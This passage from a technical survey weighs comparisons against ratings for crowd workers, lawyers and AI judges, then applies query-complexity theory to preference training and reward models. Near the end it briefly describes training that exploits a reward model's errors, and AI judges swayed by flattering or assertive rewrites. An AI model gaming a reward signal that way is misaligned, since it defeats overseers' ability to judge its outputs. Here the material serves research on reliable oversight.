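The learner can get around persistent errors by asking several crowd workers the same question and taking a vote. This works if most of the workers are right on each question. Zeng and Shen cite a survey question on which voting fails because more than 60% of respondents wrongly agreed that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania.

In one model of learning from crowds, most workers may be adversarial and may coordinate their answers. No method can learn from such a crowd alone, so the model adds a trusted expert who is always right but can answer only a few questions. The learner uses the size of the majority to decide when to ask the expert. Suppose 80% of the workers are adversarial and the other 20% are always right. If more than 80% agree on an answer, at least one of them is always right, so the answer is correct. Otherwise, the learner asks the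 expert and removes everyone who answered incorrectly, so adversarial workers risk removal when they give a wrong answer.

The number of questions for the expert depends on the share of honest workers but not on the sample size. Asking the same kind of crowd for comparisons as well as labels reduces the number of label queries from the order of d/ε to the order of log(d/ε), up to logarithmic factors. For d = 10 and ε = 1%, this is a reduction from 1,000 label queries to 7, ignoring constants. The number of comparisons is still on the order of d/ε.

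Honest workers may also make mistakes, but Zeng and Shen require these workers' error rate to be below one sixteenth of the honest share of the crowd. If 20% of the crowd is honest, each honest worker must answer any given question correctly with probability above 98.75%.

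## Whether people and AI judges compare better than they score

The query bounds so far count every question equally. They help in practice only if comparisons are easy to make and accurate, and papers often treat this as settled. *Comparative Separation* (2026), for instance, credits the psychologist L. L. Thurstone with establishing that people are more reliable when they compare than when they rate, and adds that comparing takes less mental effort.

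The claim that people and AI judges compare better than they score combines three claims: that comparisons take less time than ratings, contain less random error, and are less biased. Someone who always picks the longer of two essays is fast and consistent, but biased. Most of the evidence also concerns numerical ratings, whereas the theory uses yes/no labels.

### When comparing should win

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, model the choice as follows. Each of d items has a hidden quality between −B and B. A rating returns an item's quality plus random noise with variance σ_r². A comparison adds noise with variance σ_c² to the difference between two qualities and returns only the sign. If a researcher collects n answers, spread evenly over the items or pairs, the average squared error per item is

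dσ_r²/n

for ratings. For comparisons, it lies between

0.0008κ · dσ_c²/n and (5/κ²) · dσ_c²/n,

where κ is the probability of a right answer times the probability of a wrong one when the two qualities are as far apart as possible.

Both errors shrink in proportion to d/n, so once there are enough answers, collecting more doesn't change which method is better. A rating returns a number and a comparison only one bit, so comparing is more accurate only if its noise is low enough to make up for this. The theorem leaves the threshold very uncertain. If σ_c = 2B, κ is about 0.13, and comparing is sure to be more accurate only if σ_r is at least 17 times σ_c, while rating is sure to be more accurate only if σ_r is below about 1% of σ_c. Shah and colleagues advise measuring both kinds of noise on a few items whose true values are known.

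Anyone can turn two ratings into a comparison by checking which is higher. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) points out that concluding from this that ratings can never be worse assumes the same random variation in both kinds of answer, which an experiment can test.

### Time per answer

Shah and colleagues ran seven tasks on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk, with 100 workers each, and randomly assigned every worker to compare or to rate. The workers who compared finished sooner in all seven. But they also gave fewer answers, because each comparison used up two items. The response counts in *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) imply, for example, five comparisons per worker for ten advertising taglines. Dividing the median task times by the number of answers gives a different picture for the six tasks with known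 counts:

| Task | Seconds per comparison | Seconds per rating | Errors when comparing | Errors when ratings are turned into comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taglines | 50 | 34 | 29% | 31% |
| Relevance of search results | 10.5 | 9.3 | 22% | 27% |
| Pitch of piano notes | 13.2 | 13.4 | 20% | 31% |
| Ages from photographs | 6.2 | 7.0 | 13% | 17% |
| Distances between cities | 10.5 | 19.1 | 17% | 46% |
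| Spelling mistakes in a text | 36 | 66 | 40% | 46% |

The first two tasks have no true answer, so their "errors" are disagreements between workers. A single comparison was much faster than a single rating only for distances and spelling mistakes, where the rater had to work out a number. For taglines, a comparison took almost 50% longer.

Reading time may explain much of the difference between tasks. In *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026), eight people took about ten seconds to rate how well a caption fitted an image and were only slightly faster at comparing, which involved about twice as much reading. People can take in two pictures at a glance, and *Modeling Art Evaluations from Comparative Judgments* (2026) reports larger time savings for paintings. In that survey, which had only five raters, comparing took 14 seconds instead of 25 for abstract art and 7.5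 instead of 29 for representational art.

The largest recent test used long documents. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had the AI model Claude Opus 4.6 write legal work at three levels of quality for 30 tasks. For each task, a lawyer either scored three documents against a rubric (a list of criteria worth points) or compared the three possible pairs. The 51 lawyers took a median of 1.9 minutes per comparison and 4.7 minutes per rubric. The design favours comparing because filling in a rubric takes longer than giving one overall score, and because each document appeared in two of the three pairs, so a lawyer had only one new document to read per comparison on average.

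#### Selecting and ranking

Larger questions get more information per answer but take longer. In Martín-Urcelay, Lee and colleagues' *Beyond Labels* (2026), an annotator sees several words and either picks and labels the most positive (or most negative) one, or ranks them all and marks where the positive ones end. To classify words with 75% accuracy, a simulated learner needed 1,310 labels, 468 selections from four words, or 191 rankings of four words.

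The same researchers timed people on both kinds of question. Selecting from s words took about 4.0 + 0.63s seconds, and ranking them took about 4.4s − 0.3 seconds. The total time comes to 95 minutes for labelling, 51 for selecting and 55 for ranking, so ranking uses 85% fewer questions than labelling but cuts the time by only 42%.

Even this saving is uncertain, because nobody measured how long a single label takes. Martín-Urcelay and colleagues use 4.37 seconds, which matches the average of their two formulas at s = 1. If a label took 2.5 seconds, ranking four words would save almost no time. They also simulated the answers from existing rating data, so the experiment doesn't test whether people rank more accurately than they label.

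### Random error

In all seven of Shah and colleagues' tasks, people's direct comparisons had lower error rates than comparisons derived from their ratings. The gap ranged from 2 percentage points for taglines to 29 for distances. People therefore don't seem to compare by silently rating both items. Differences in how generously people rate can't explain the gap, because each derived comparison used two ratings from the same worker, so that worker's generosity cancels out. The error rates for direct comparisons are still far above the ε² that sorting-based learners can tolerate.

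In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested ratings and comparisons on the same 150 Chinese paintings. Five experts in each of three categories rated the paintings from 1 to 5 on five aspects and also compared half of all possible pairs. The experts agreed with each other more when they compared. Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings are identical, averaged 0.795 for comparisons and 0.697 for ratings. Each expert gave about twelve times as many comparisons as ratings, but comparisons still produced more agreement when Zhao and colleagues equalised the numbers.

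Zhao and colleagues still needed ratings to put the paintings on the 1-to-5 scale, just as a learner needs labels to find the offset of a boundary. They used paintings whose ratings agreed closely as fixed points. Without these fixed points, two standard ways of turning comparisons into scores differed by an average of 0.28 points, up from 0.16.

AI judges, language models that evaluate other models' outputs, also tend to agree more when they compare. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) measured how well two AI judges agreed on the merits of six candidate pieces of advice in each of 300 situations. Their judgments correlated at 0.71 when they compared the candidates and 0.36 when they scored them. Averaging 1.6 comparisons or about seven scores per candidate would raise the correlation to 0.8, according to a standard formula.

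Agreement with people improved much less. The AI comparisons matched the majority of human rankings 73% of the time, compared with 63–69% for the scores. *Multi-Dimensional Comparative Scale Construction for Efficient Personalized Subjective Judgment in High-Traffic Applications* (2026) found a similar advantage of 2.0 to 5.6 percentage points in agreement with human ratings of emotional reactions to news. Two judges may agree closely because they share a bias, which averaging does not remove.

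### Biases that comparing can magnify

In Yang and colleagues' study, lawyers preferred the document written to the higher standard in 66.9% of comparisons, but it received the higher rubric score in only 54.2% of pairs. However, the better document was also longer in 99.3% of pairs. To test the role of length, the researchers had the model rewrite the weaker document to be longer than the excellent one, and 12 of the lawyers judged 300 such pairs again. The excellent document's share of wins fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

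If reversing the lengths changes only the sign of the length effect L and leaves the effect of everything else Q the same, then

0.5 + Q + L = 0.703 and 0.5 + Q − L = 0.437.

This gives L = 13.3 percentage points and Q = 7.0, so about two thirds of the lawyers' advantage over a coin flip was associated with length. The estimate is rough, with a 95% interval for Q of 0.7 to 13.2 points. Some of L may also be legitimate, since longer legal documents often contain more analysis. The lawyers did not score the rewritten documents with rubrics, so nobody knows whether length would have affected rubric scores less.

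Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested both comparing and scoring with AI judges. They took pairs of chatbot answers and rewrote the losing one to sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering, without changing its facts. The rewriting flipped about 35% of verdicts when the judges compared the two answers and only 9% when they scored each one from 1 to 7.

Part of this difference could arise because scores are coarse. A judge that gives every answer a 6, for example, can never change its verdict. In a second experiment, though, one answer broke up to three formatting instructions that a program could check. Comparing and scoring both usually identified the better answer until the researchers made the worse one more assertive. Comparing then became much less accurate, while scoring hardly changed. When two answers are nearly equal on the intended criterion,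 a judge comparing them may be swayed by the more noticeable difference in tone. The judges were open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and newer models may be harder to distract.

#### Position bias

Some AI judges also favour the answer shown in a particular position. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, showed 21 judges the same pairs in both orders and measured how far the first position's share of wins was from 50%. The difference was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for the small model Qwen 3 8B. Repeating a question does not reveal this bias. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash both scored above 0.95 for consistency over repeated runs, although their position biases exceeded 10 points.

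A low average position bias does not guarantee that individual verdicts are unbiased. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), GPT-4.1-mini favoured the first answer on 17 of 29 questions, which is compatible with chance, but 24 of the 29 showed a significant position effect when tested separately. The bias also varies with the task. Norman and colleagues measured a bias of only 4.1 points for Claude Haiku 4.5 on chatbot answers, but on summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) found 908 pairs where the same model's verdict depended on the order. In 87% of them, it chose whichever summary came second both times. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had only 142 order-dependent pairs.

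According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), position bias is strongest when the two answers are close in quality. This is a problem for a learner that sorts examples, because it has to compare neighbours in the order.

The usual remedy is to ask in both orders and count a changed verdict as a tie, which doubles the number of comparisons. Order can also bias scoring. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that AI judges favour score options at certain positions in a rubric's list, although a few random reorderings reduced the resulting error for most models.

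### Ties and cycles

Ratings often show a tie between two items where comparisons show a winner, or the reverse. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) collected both kinds of judgment on the same pairs of chatbot answers and allowed "equal" as a choice in the comparisons. The two methods gave different results for about 60% of pairs, both with human judges and with GPT-3.5-Turbo. Most of the conflicts involved ties. For the human annotators, one method produced a tie and the other a winner in 45% of pairs, while the two produced opposite winners in only 14%. Separate groups of 13 people did the rating and the comparing, so some of the conflict is ordinary disagreement between people.

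AI judges may fail to declare a tie even when one is correct. When answers followed every instruction equally well, Tripathi and colleagues' judges gave them equal scores in 85–93% of cases but declared a tie in only 2–7% of comparisons. Ties also make accuracy harder to measure. Norman and colleagues report that judges that match human verdicts on chatbot answers about 85% of the time have a chance-corrected agreement, Cohen's κ, of only about 0.48. With two equally common verdicts, 85% agreement would give a κ of 0.70. The difference between 0.70 and 0.48 probably comes from ties, because the 85% figure excludes pairs that people called equal.

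Comparisons can also form cycles (A over B, B over C, C over A), which no score function can fit. Tripathi and colleagues found such cycles in 7.6% of samples with a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model and 10.8% with an 8-billion-parameter one.

Random errors alone could explain these rates. If each comparison is independently wrong with probability e, three items form a cycle when only the comparison of the best with the worst is wrong, or when only that one is right. The total probability is

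e(1 − e)²  +  e²(1 − e) = e(1 − e),

so error rates of about 8% and 12% would be enough. In line with this, *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found more cycles with a weaker judge and, for GPT-4-Turbo, when the compared models were closer in quality.

However, cycles are a poor guide to accuracy. A judge that always prefers the longer answer never produces a cycle, even when the longer answer is worse. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that letting judges reason step by step before comparing made them more accurate but produced more cycles.

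### The break-even point

For items of similar quality, it is possible to work out a much sharper threshold than the one in Shah and colleagues' theorem. Suppose two items differ in quality by a small amount Δ. A comparison is then right with probability 1/2 + λ_c, where

λ_c ≈ Δ/(σ_c√(2π)).

The share of right answers in m comparisons has a variance of about 1/(4m). Converted back into a difference in quality, this is πσ_c²/(2m). With n comparisons spread evenly over many items, each item takes part in 2n/d of them, so the squared error per item is about

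(π/4) · dσ_c²/n,

compared with dσ_r²/n for ratings.

The noise levels follow from the error rates. The difference between two ratings has a noise variance of 2σ_r², so the ratings put the pair in the right order with probability 1/2 + λ_r, where λ_r ≈ Δ/(2σ_r√π). Let t_c and t_r be the times for one comparison and one rating. For the same total time, comparing gives the smaller error if

t_c/t_r < (2/π) · (λ_c/λ_r)².

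If both methods are equally accurate, a comparison must take less than 64% as long as a rating. If they take equally long and ratings put 30% of pairs in the wrong order, comparisons must be wrong less than 25% of the time. For isolated pairs, the limit on comparison time doubles, because ordering each pair takes two ratings that can't be reused for other pairs.

| Task | Measured t_c/t_r | Comparing wins below |
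|---|---|---|
| Taglines | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| Search results | 1.1 | 0.9 |
| Ages | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Piano notes | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.55 | 4 |
| City distances | 0.55 | 43 |
| Legal documents | 0.4 | 10 |

Rating wins for taglines and search results, and the result for ages is too close to call. The limits for spelling and distances are imprecise because the ratings beat a coin flip by only four percentage points, but comparing would still win if that advantage were twice as large. For the legal documents, counting only the 7 points that were not associated with length lowers the limit from 10 to about 1.8, assuming the rubrics' accuracy stays the same. Comparing still wins easily because the rubrics took so long.

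The case for comparing is weaker with AI judges. In the study of AI advice, they matched the human majority 73% of the time when comparing and 63–69% when scoring, which makes one comparison worth between 0.9 and 2 scores. Measured by how well the two AI models agreed with each other, one comparison would be worth more than four scores. But a judge has to read four answers to make a comparison in both orders, and only one to give a score. If reading accounts for most of the cost, comparing is about as efficient as scoring for getting AI judges to agree with each other, but less efficient for matching human judgments.

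## What the theory implies for training AI on preferences

Developers train language models on hundreds of thousands of comparisons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a person or an AI judge makes each comparison by picking the better of two answers to the same prompt. The logarithmic query bounds apply only in part, because preference training departs from several of the theorems' assumptions. If they applied fully, a few hundred or a few thousand well-chosen comparisons might be enough.

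### From pairs of answers to a reward model

Most preference training relies on the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each answer y to a prompt x a hidden score r(x, y), and assumes that an annotator prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−[r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)])).

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time. An answer that scores 1 point higher than the other wins 73% of the time, and one that scores 3 points higher wins 95% of the time.

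A reward model is a neural network that estimates these scores, usually a language model whose last layer of features are combined into a single number. Training adjusts its weights to make the observed choices as probable as possible, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes as logistic regression on reward differences. The developer then adjusts the language model that writes the answers so that they get higher scores, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. A popular alternative, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on the pairs.

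Preference data for reward modelling are much sparser than the data in an ordinary ranking problem. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, contrast reward modelling with a public chatbot ranking that used 1.7 million comparisons of 130 models, more than 26,000 per model. In reward modelling, each answer typically appears in one pair, so N answers come with only N/2 comparisons. The choices alone cannot rank an answer in one pair against an answer in another. A reward model, like a halfspace learner, can do so only because the answers share features.

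The two settings therefore correspond closely. The overseer in the table is the person or AI system whose judgment the training is meant to follow.

| Comparison-query theory | Preference training |
|---|---|
| Example | A prompt together with one answer |
| Score function f | How good the overseer considers the answer |
| Label query | Is this answer acceptable? |
| Comparison query | Which of these two answers is better? |
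| Pool | Answers that the model has generated |
| Learned classifier | A reward model with a cut-off |

### The argument for comparisons as oversight

Suppose a developer has a million answers and wants to know which ones the overseer would accept. The overseer cannot read them all, but the earlier theorems say that a number of questions logarithmic in the size of the pool is enough, provided that the data are well behaved and that:

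- the learner chooses each pair in the light of earlier answers;
- the overseer gives some absolute labels as well as comparisons;
- the overseer can compare any two items in the pool;
- the score is a simple function, such as a linear one, of known features;
- the overseer's answers all fit a single score.

The conclusion follows if these premises are true, so the argument is only as good as the premises are in practice.

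### Choosing pairs adaptively

Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, show how much adaptive choice can matter. They place n items at known positions in d dimensions and assume that the overseer ranks them by their distance from an unknown ideal point. Linear scores are the limiting case in which the ideal point is very far away. Each comparison then reveals which side of the hyperplane halfway between the two items contains the ideal point.

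The algorithm takes the items in random order and compares each new one with those already ranked. It asks the overseer only when earlier answers don't determine the result. After k items, the answers confine the ideal point to a small cell, and the chance that they don't determine any given comparison with the next item is of order d/k². The next item has k possible comparisons, so it needs about d/k questions. Summed over all n items, this gives a total of order d log n questions, on average over all the rankings that the positions allow.

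For 1,024 items in ten dimensions, the figures are as follows.

| Way of ranking 1,024 items with d = 10 | Comparisons |
|---|---|
| The formula d log₂ n, without its constant | 100 |
| Minimum for any yes/no questions, on average | 168 |
| Ordinary sorting, n log₂ n | 10,240 |
| Random pairs, for an even chance of fixing the ranking | at least 489,000 |
| All pairs | 523,776 |

The minimum comes from counting the possible rankings. The positions allow about n^(2d)/(2^d d!) rankings, which is 2¹⁶⁸ here, so the true total must be somewhat larger than the formula gives. In Jamieson and Nowak's simulations with 100 items, the algorithm never used more than twice the minimum. At the same ratio, 1,024 items would take at most about 340 comparisons.

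Random pairs do so badly because the final cell has at least ten sides, and each side is a comparison the learner has to make. A random half of all pairs includes ten particular comparisons only about once in a thousand tries. Adaptive choice can also do badly, because even in the plane, some arrangements of the items can force any method to make n − 1 comparisons.

The gap between random and adaptive comparisons is smaller if the learner may get some pairs wrong than if it must recover an exact ranking. When the score is linear in d features, predicting the outcome of a comparison means learning a halfspace from labelled differences. Reaching an error of ε takes order d/ε random comparisons, or order d log(1/ε) adaptive ones on well-behaved data. Ignoring constants, ten features require 200 random comparisons or 43 adaptive ones for an error of 5%, and 10,000 random or 100 adaptive for an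 error of 0.1%. The exponential saving is large only if the developer needs, and the overseer can support, very high accuracy. Adding labels to random comparisons does not provide the same saving, since Hopkins and colleagues proved that a passive learner still needs order 1/ε examples.

Most preference training does not choose pairs adaptively. According to *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025), most implementations collect preference data once, from fixed models, and train the reward model on that dataset.

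### A separate zero point for every prompt

In the theory, comparisons leave one zero point undetermined for the whole pool, and a few labels fix it. Preference training leaves one undetermined for each prompt, because annotators usually compare two answers to the same prompt. A reward model could therefore add a different constant c(x) to the scores for each prompt x without changing the probability of any comparison.

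This does no harm in ordinary training. Adding c(x) to every answer's score raises the average score for that prompt by c(x), whatever the language model does, so the best way of answering stays the same. The offset matters when someone uses the score to decide whether to show an answer at all. If every answer to a prompt contains dangerous instructions, comparisons can identify the least dangerous one, but its score may still be higher than that of a harmless answer to another prompt.

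In the linear case, suppose one feature records whether the prompt asks for medical advice. Both answers to a prompt have the same value of this feature, so it cancels when the learner subtracts one answer's features from the other's, and no number of comparisons reveals its weight. The data therefore wouldn't show whether an overseer holds all medical answers to a stricter standard.

Separate offsets also increase the number of labels needed. Suppose there are 1,000 prompts with 16 answers each, and comparisons have already put the answers in order. If all 16,000 answers form a single ranking, a binary search finds the cut-off with 14 labels. If each prompt has its own ranking and cut-off, each needs up to five labels, or 5,000 in total. That is less than a third of the pool, but it grows in proportion to the number of prompts. The learner can use fewer labels if the offsets depend on a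 few known features of the prompt, because it only has to find the weights of those features.

Real reward models show signs of this problem. For each of ten prompts, *InfAlign* (2024) compares the scores of 100 answers with their ranks. The relation between score and rank varied between prompts, so the same score could correspond to different ranks. Some of this variation may be legitimate, since good answers are easier to produce for some prompts. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends treating such scores mainly as relative rankings unless someone has checked their calibration.

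#### Comparing answers to different prompts

The obvious remedy is to ask annotators to compare answers to different prompts, and Sun and colleagues find nothing in the theory that rules this out. They argue that such comparisons should be more accurate, because two answers by one model to the same prompt tend to have similar scores and so are hard to tell apart. If an annotator's accuracy depends only on the difference between the scores, and the scores for each prompt follow a bell curve whose spread equals the annotator's noise scale, the annotator picks the better of two answers to the same prompt 67.5% of the time. If the average score also varies between prompts, with three times the variance found within a prompt, accuracy on pairs from different prompts is about 78%.

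Much of this gain comes from pairs in which one prompt has better answers than the other. Such pairs help to fix the offsets but teach the learner less about which answer to a given prompt is better. The calculation also assumes that comparing a poem with a piece of code is no harder than comparing two poems whose scores differ by the same amount. That seems doubtful, and annotators may not share a standard for comparing poems with code. Without cross-domain comparisons, however, *ResponseRank* (2025) points out that the data give no basis for comparing scores across the two domains. Absolute labels on a sample of prompts may be the simpler way to connect the domains.

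### A simple score in fixed features

Every inference in the earlier sections relies on a score that is linear in features the learner knows. A reward model meets this condition in a limited sense, because its last step is often a linear function of the last layer's features. When Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, replaced this linear step with a small neural network, their standard algorithms did no better, so keeping the step linear seems to do little harm. But training changes the features as well as the weights, and the cone rule cannot guarantee a label when the positions of the examples move with each new answer. *ActiveDPO* (2025) notes that DPO's reward is not linear and criticises methods that assume it is.

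Even if the features were fixed, there would be many of them. For 3,000 features and an error of 1%, the formula d log₂(1/ε) gives about 20,000 comparisons, ignoring constant factors. That is far fewer than the 300,000 that d/ε gives for random pairs, but still too many for one careful expert to supply.

Using few features has the opposite drawback, because the score may not fit them. Jamieson and Nowak tested a noise-tolerant version of their algorithm on human judgments of how similar 100 audio signals were. They first used the judgments to place the signals in two or three dimensions. The algorithm then queried only 14.5% of the pairs in two dimensions and 18.5% in three, and its rankings contradicted 31% and 29% of people's comparisons. Rankings read directly off the positions contradicted 23% and 21%. Most of the disagreement therefore came from positions that fit the judgments poorly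 or from inconsistent judgments, and querying every pair would not have removed it.

### A consistent overseer

The Bradley–Terry model contradicts the assumption of error-free answers. If two responses' scores differ by a small amount Δ, the annotator prefers the better response with probability of about 1/2 + Δ/4, so near ties are almost coin flips. Establishing the order with 95% confidence takes about 13 independent answers at Δ = 1 and about 1,100 at Δ = 0.1. The logarithmic bound therefore no longer holds for a learner that has to get near ties right, as under Tsybakov noise.

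The source of the randomness also matters. Sun and colleagues derive the Bradley–Terry model by drawing an annotator at random from a population in which each person adds their own bias to a common score. Suppose 60% of annotators always prefer a short answer and 40% always prefer a long one. The model fits this with a score difference of ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.4, the same as if every annotator chose the short answer 60% of the time. More comparisons would make this estimate more precise but would not reveal the two groups.

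### Choosing pairs when answers are noisy

A learner that cannot infer labels with certainty can still select the queries likely to be most informative. Several methods do this by estimating how uncertain the current reward model is about each pair.

Active preference optimization, by Das and colleagues, queries the pair whose score difference has the widest confidence interval. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, object that the position of the interval matters as much as its width. An interval from 1 to 5 already shows which answer is better, while a narrower one from −0.2 to 0.3 does not. Their greedy method therefore queries the pair whose interval would have to shrink most before it excluded zero.

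Zhao and Jun illustrate the difference with d pairs, where comparing one pair gives no information about the others. The scores differ by 1 in every pair except one, where they differ by a small Δ. Querying the pair with the widest interval spreads the comparisons evenly and requires on the order of d/Δ² of them. The greedy method soon stops querying the easy pairs and requires on the order of d + 1/Δ². For 100 pairs and Δ = 0.1, that is 10,000 comparisons versus 200, ignoring constants and logarithms. Both methods keep the 1/Δ² term because a near tie is hard to judge whichever questions are chosen. They also report better reward-model accuracy than earlier methods on real preference datasets, though their theory assumes fixed features and a linear score.

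#### The subspace method

Neural networks make uncertainty hard to estimate because they have so many weights. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, let the weights vary along only 200 directions. After each answer, an extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for tracking a moving object from noisy measurements, updates the probable position within this subspace. The learner then draws 100 plausible reward models and looks for the pair with the highest expected information gain:

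(entropy of the average prediction) − (average entropy of the individual predictions).

Suppose half the plausible models give answer A a 95% chance of winning and the other half give it 5%. The average prediction is 50%, which has an entropy of 1 bit, while each model's prediction has an entropy of 0.29 bits. The overseer's choice therefore provides an average of 0.71 bits of information about which models are right. If every model instead predicts 50%, both entropies are 1 bit and the choice provides no information about the models. A learner that asked about the least predictable pair would rate the two questions equally.

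Zhou and Biyik tested the method on 12 simulated robot-control datasets with 60 questions each. It predicted preferences at least as well as four established ways of estimating uncertainty, and training took about a fifth as long as with an ensemble of separate networks. Information gain was the only rule for selecting questions that did at least as well as random choice for all five methods. The labels came from a simulated overseer that followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly. None of the methods predicted preferences well on crowdsourced labels, which Zhou and Biyik attribute to differences between annotators. The networks were tiny by current standards, and Zhou and Biyik leave open whether the approach would work for reward models built on large language models.

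### Experiments on language models

The largest reported saving comes from Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They trained a nine-billion-parameter language model, updating both it and its reward model after every 64 choices. For each prompt, the model generated 16 answers, and 100 small networks attached to the reward model predicted the outcome of every possible pair. The algorithm then selected the pair on which their predictions varied most. For a question about a sentence's sentiment, it selected the pair "positive" and "Neutral", and ranked "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." as the least informative pair.

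With fewer than 20,000 choices, this algorithm matched a standard one that used 200,000. Asghari and colleagues extrapolate to a thousandfold reduction at a million choices, but did not run that experiment. The two algorithms differed in more than how they selected pairs, so the tenfold reduction can't be attributed to selection alone. The standard algorithm collected all its pairs from the original model, whereas the new one drew them from a model that kept improving. The new algorithm also used a modified training rule that prevents a collapse in performance. The overseer was another reward model that made Bradley–Terry choices, so it had a single score by construction. Asghari and colleagues put the gains in earlier work at two- to fivefold.

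In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) tested how the choice of pairs affects training. They generated answers to each prompt with 30 models, changed only the rule for selecting two of the answers, and trained a language model and a separate reward model on the results. The table gives the improvement over the starting model, averaged over four benchmarks for the language model and measured on one benchmark for the reward model.

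| How the rule selects two answers | Language model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| The pair with the least certain outcome | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Two answers that are both likely to be the best | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| One likely to be the best, one likely to be the worst | +0.127 | +0.312 |
| The pair with the largest plausible gap in quality | +0.120 | +0.339 |
| Always the same large and small model, without a judge | +0.137 | +0.100 |

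The language model did better with 5,000 to 10,000 pairs selected for a large gap than with 60,000 random pairs. Selection reduced the amount of data needed much less for reward models, which took about 40,000 selected pairs to match the full dataset.

These results fit the theory badly. In theory, a learner should find the overseer's score by asking about pairs it can't yet predict, but that rule was worse than random for the language model and no clear improvement for the reward model. The method in the last row assumes that the larger model's answer is always better and asks no questions, yet it produced the best language model and the worst reward model. A gain in benchmark scores is therefore poor evidence that a method has learned an overseer's judgment with fewer questions.

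In other experiments, choosing which pairs to compare had almost no benefit. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trained four models of up to seven billion parameters with DPO, using fresh answers from the model being trained. Its active method picked the prompts on which the model was least certain, then the pairs with the largest gap in implied reward. This method had no consistent advantage over random pairs, even with GPT-5 models as judges, and each cycle of questions and training took about 20 times as long. It helped one model, Gemma-2B, which sometimes collapsed when trained on random pairs. With one of the judges, Gemma-2B's scores on general benchmarks fell by an average of 9.6 points when it was trained on random pairs, but did not fall when it was trained on selected ones.

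Both Oh and colleagues and Melikidze and colleagues favoured large gaps, so the difference in their results probably comes from the pool of answers. Thirty models of very different sizes produce both good and bad answers, whereas several answers by one model tend to be of similar quality. Oh and colleagues suggest that a model's own fresh answers are already informative enough for a random choice to work well, but they tested only one selection method. The best pairs may also depend on the model, since *ActiveDPO* reports that two models trained on the same three sets of pairs improved by very different amounts.

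### Learning the overseer's mistakes

Even if every premise were true, the learner would find out only what the overseer thinks. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of an annotator who rewards a confident but wrong answer. If the overseer's score gives weight to confidence, an efficient learner recovers that weight sooner. A reliable learner's guarantee has the same limit, because it proves only that the overseer would accept an answer, not that the answer is correct.

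If the overseer judges 90% of answers correctly and the learner disagrees with the overseer on a share ε of all answers, the learner's accuracy lies between 90% − ε and 90% + ε. Reducing ε from 1% to 0.1% might take only a few more rounds of questions, but the learner's accuracy would still be at most 90.1%.

### From labels to a good policy

The theorems are about how many questions it takes to label a pool, while a developer wants a model that gives good answers, called a good policy in reinforcement learning. The developer's goal is easier in one respect, because finding the best of 16 answers takes 15 error-free comparisons, while sorting all 16 takes at least 45 in the worst case. Zhao and Jun nevertheless want a reward model to order every pair correctly, because a model that picks the best answer may still be unable to tell the second-best from the third.

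In another respect it is harder, because training selects for answers with high scores and so tends to find the reward model's mistakes. Suppose a reward model overrates one answer in 1,000 so badly that the answer scores above every good one. Its error rate on random answers is 0.1%, but if the developer generates 1,000 answers and keeps the highest-scoring one, the probability of keeping an overrated answer is 1 − 0.999^1000, or 63%. Oh and colleagues saw something similar with a weak judge. Their models often won more than 90% of comparisons against the starting model according to that judge, while their accuracy on general benchmarks fell by more than ten points.

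A more accurate reward model does not always lead to a better policy. Zhou and Biyik's active methods differed in how well their learned rewards predicted preferences, but robot controllers trained on those rewards all performed similarly, and close to controllers trained on the true reward. Zhao and Jun list the effect of reward-model accuracy on the final language model as an open question.

Asking fewer questions could still improve oversight if the developer uses the money saved to get better judgments. With a tenth as many comparisons, the same budget allows ten times as long on each one, which leaves time to check facts or consult a specialist. Asghari and colleagues suggest having an AI system help the overseer, for example by explaining why one response is better and having a person check the explanation.
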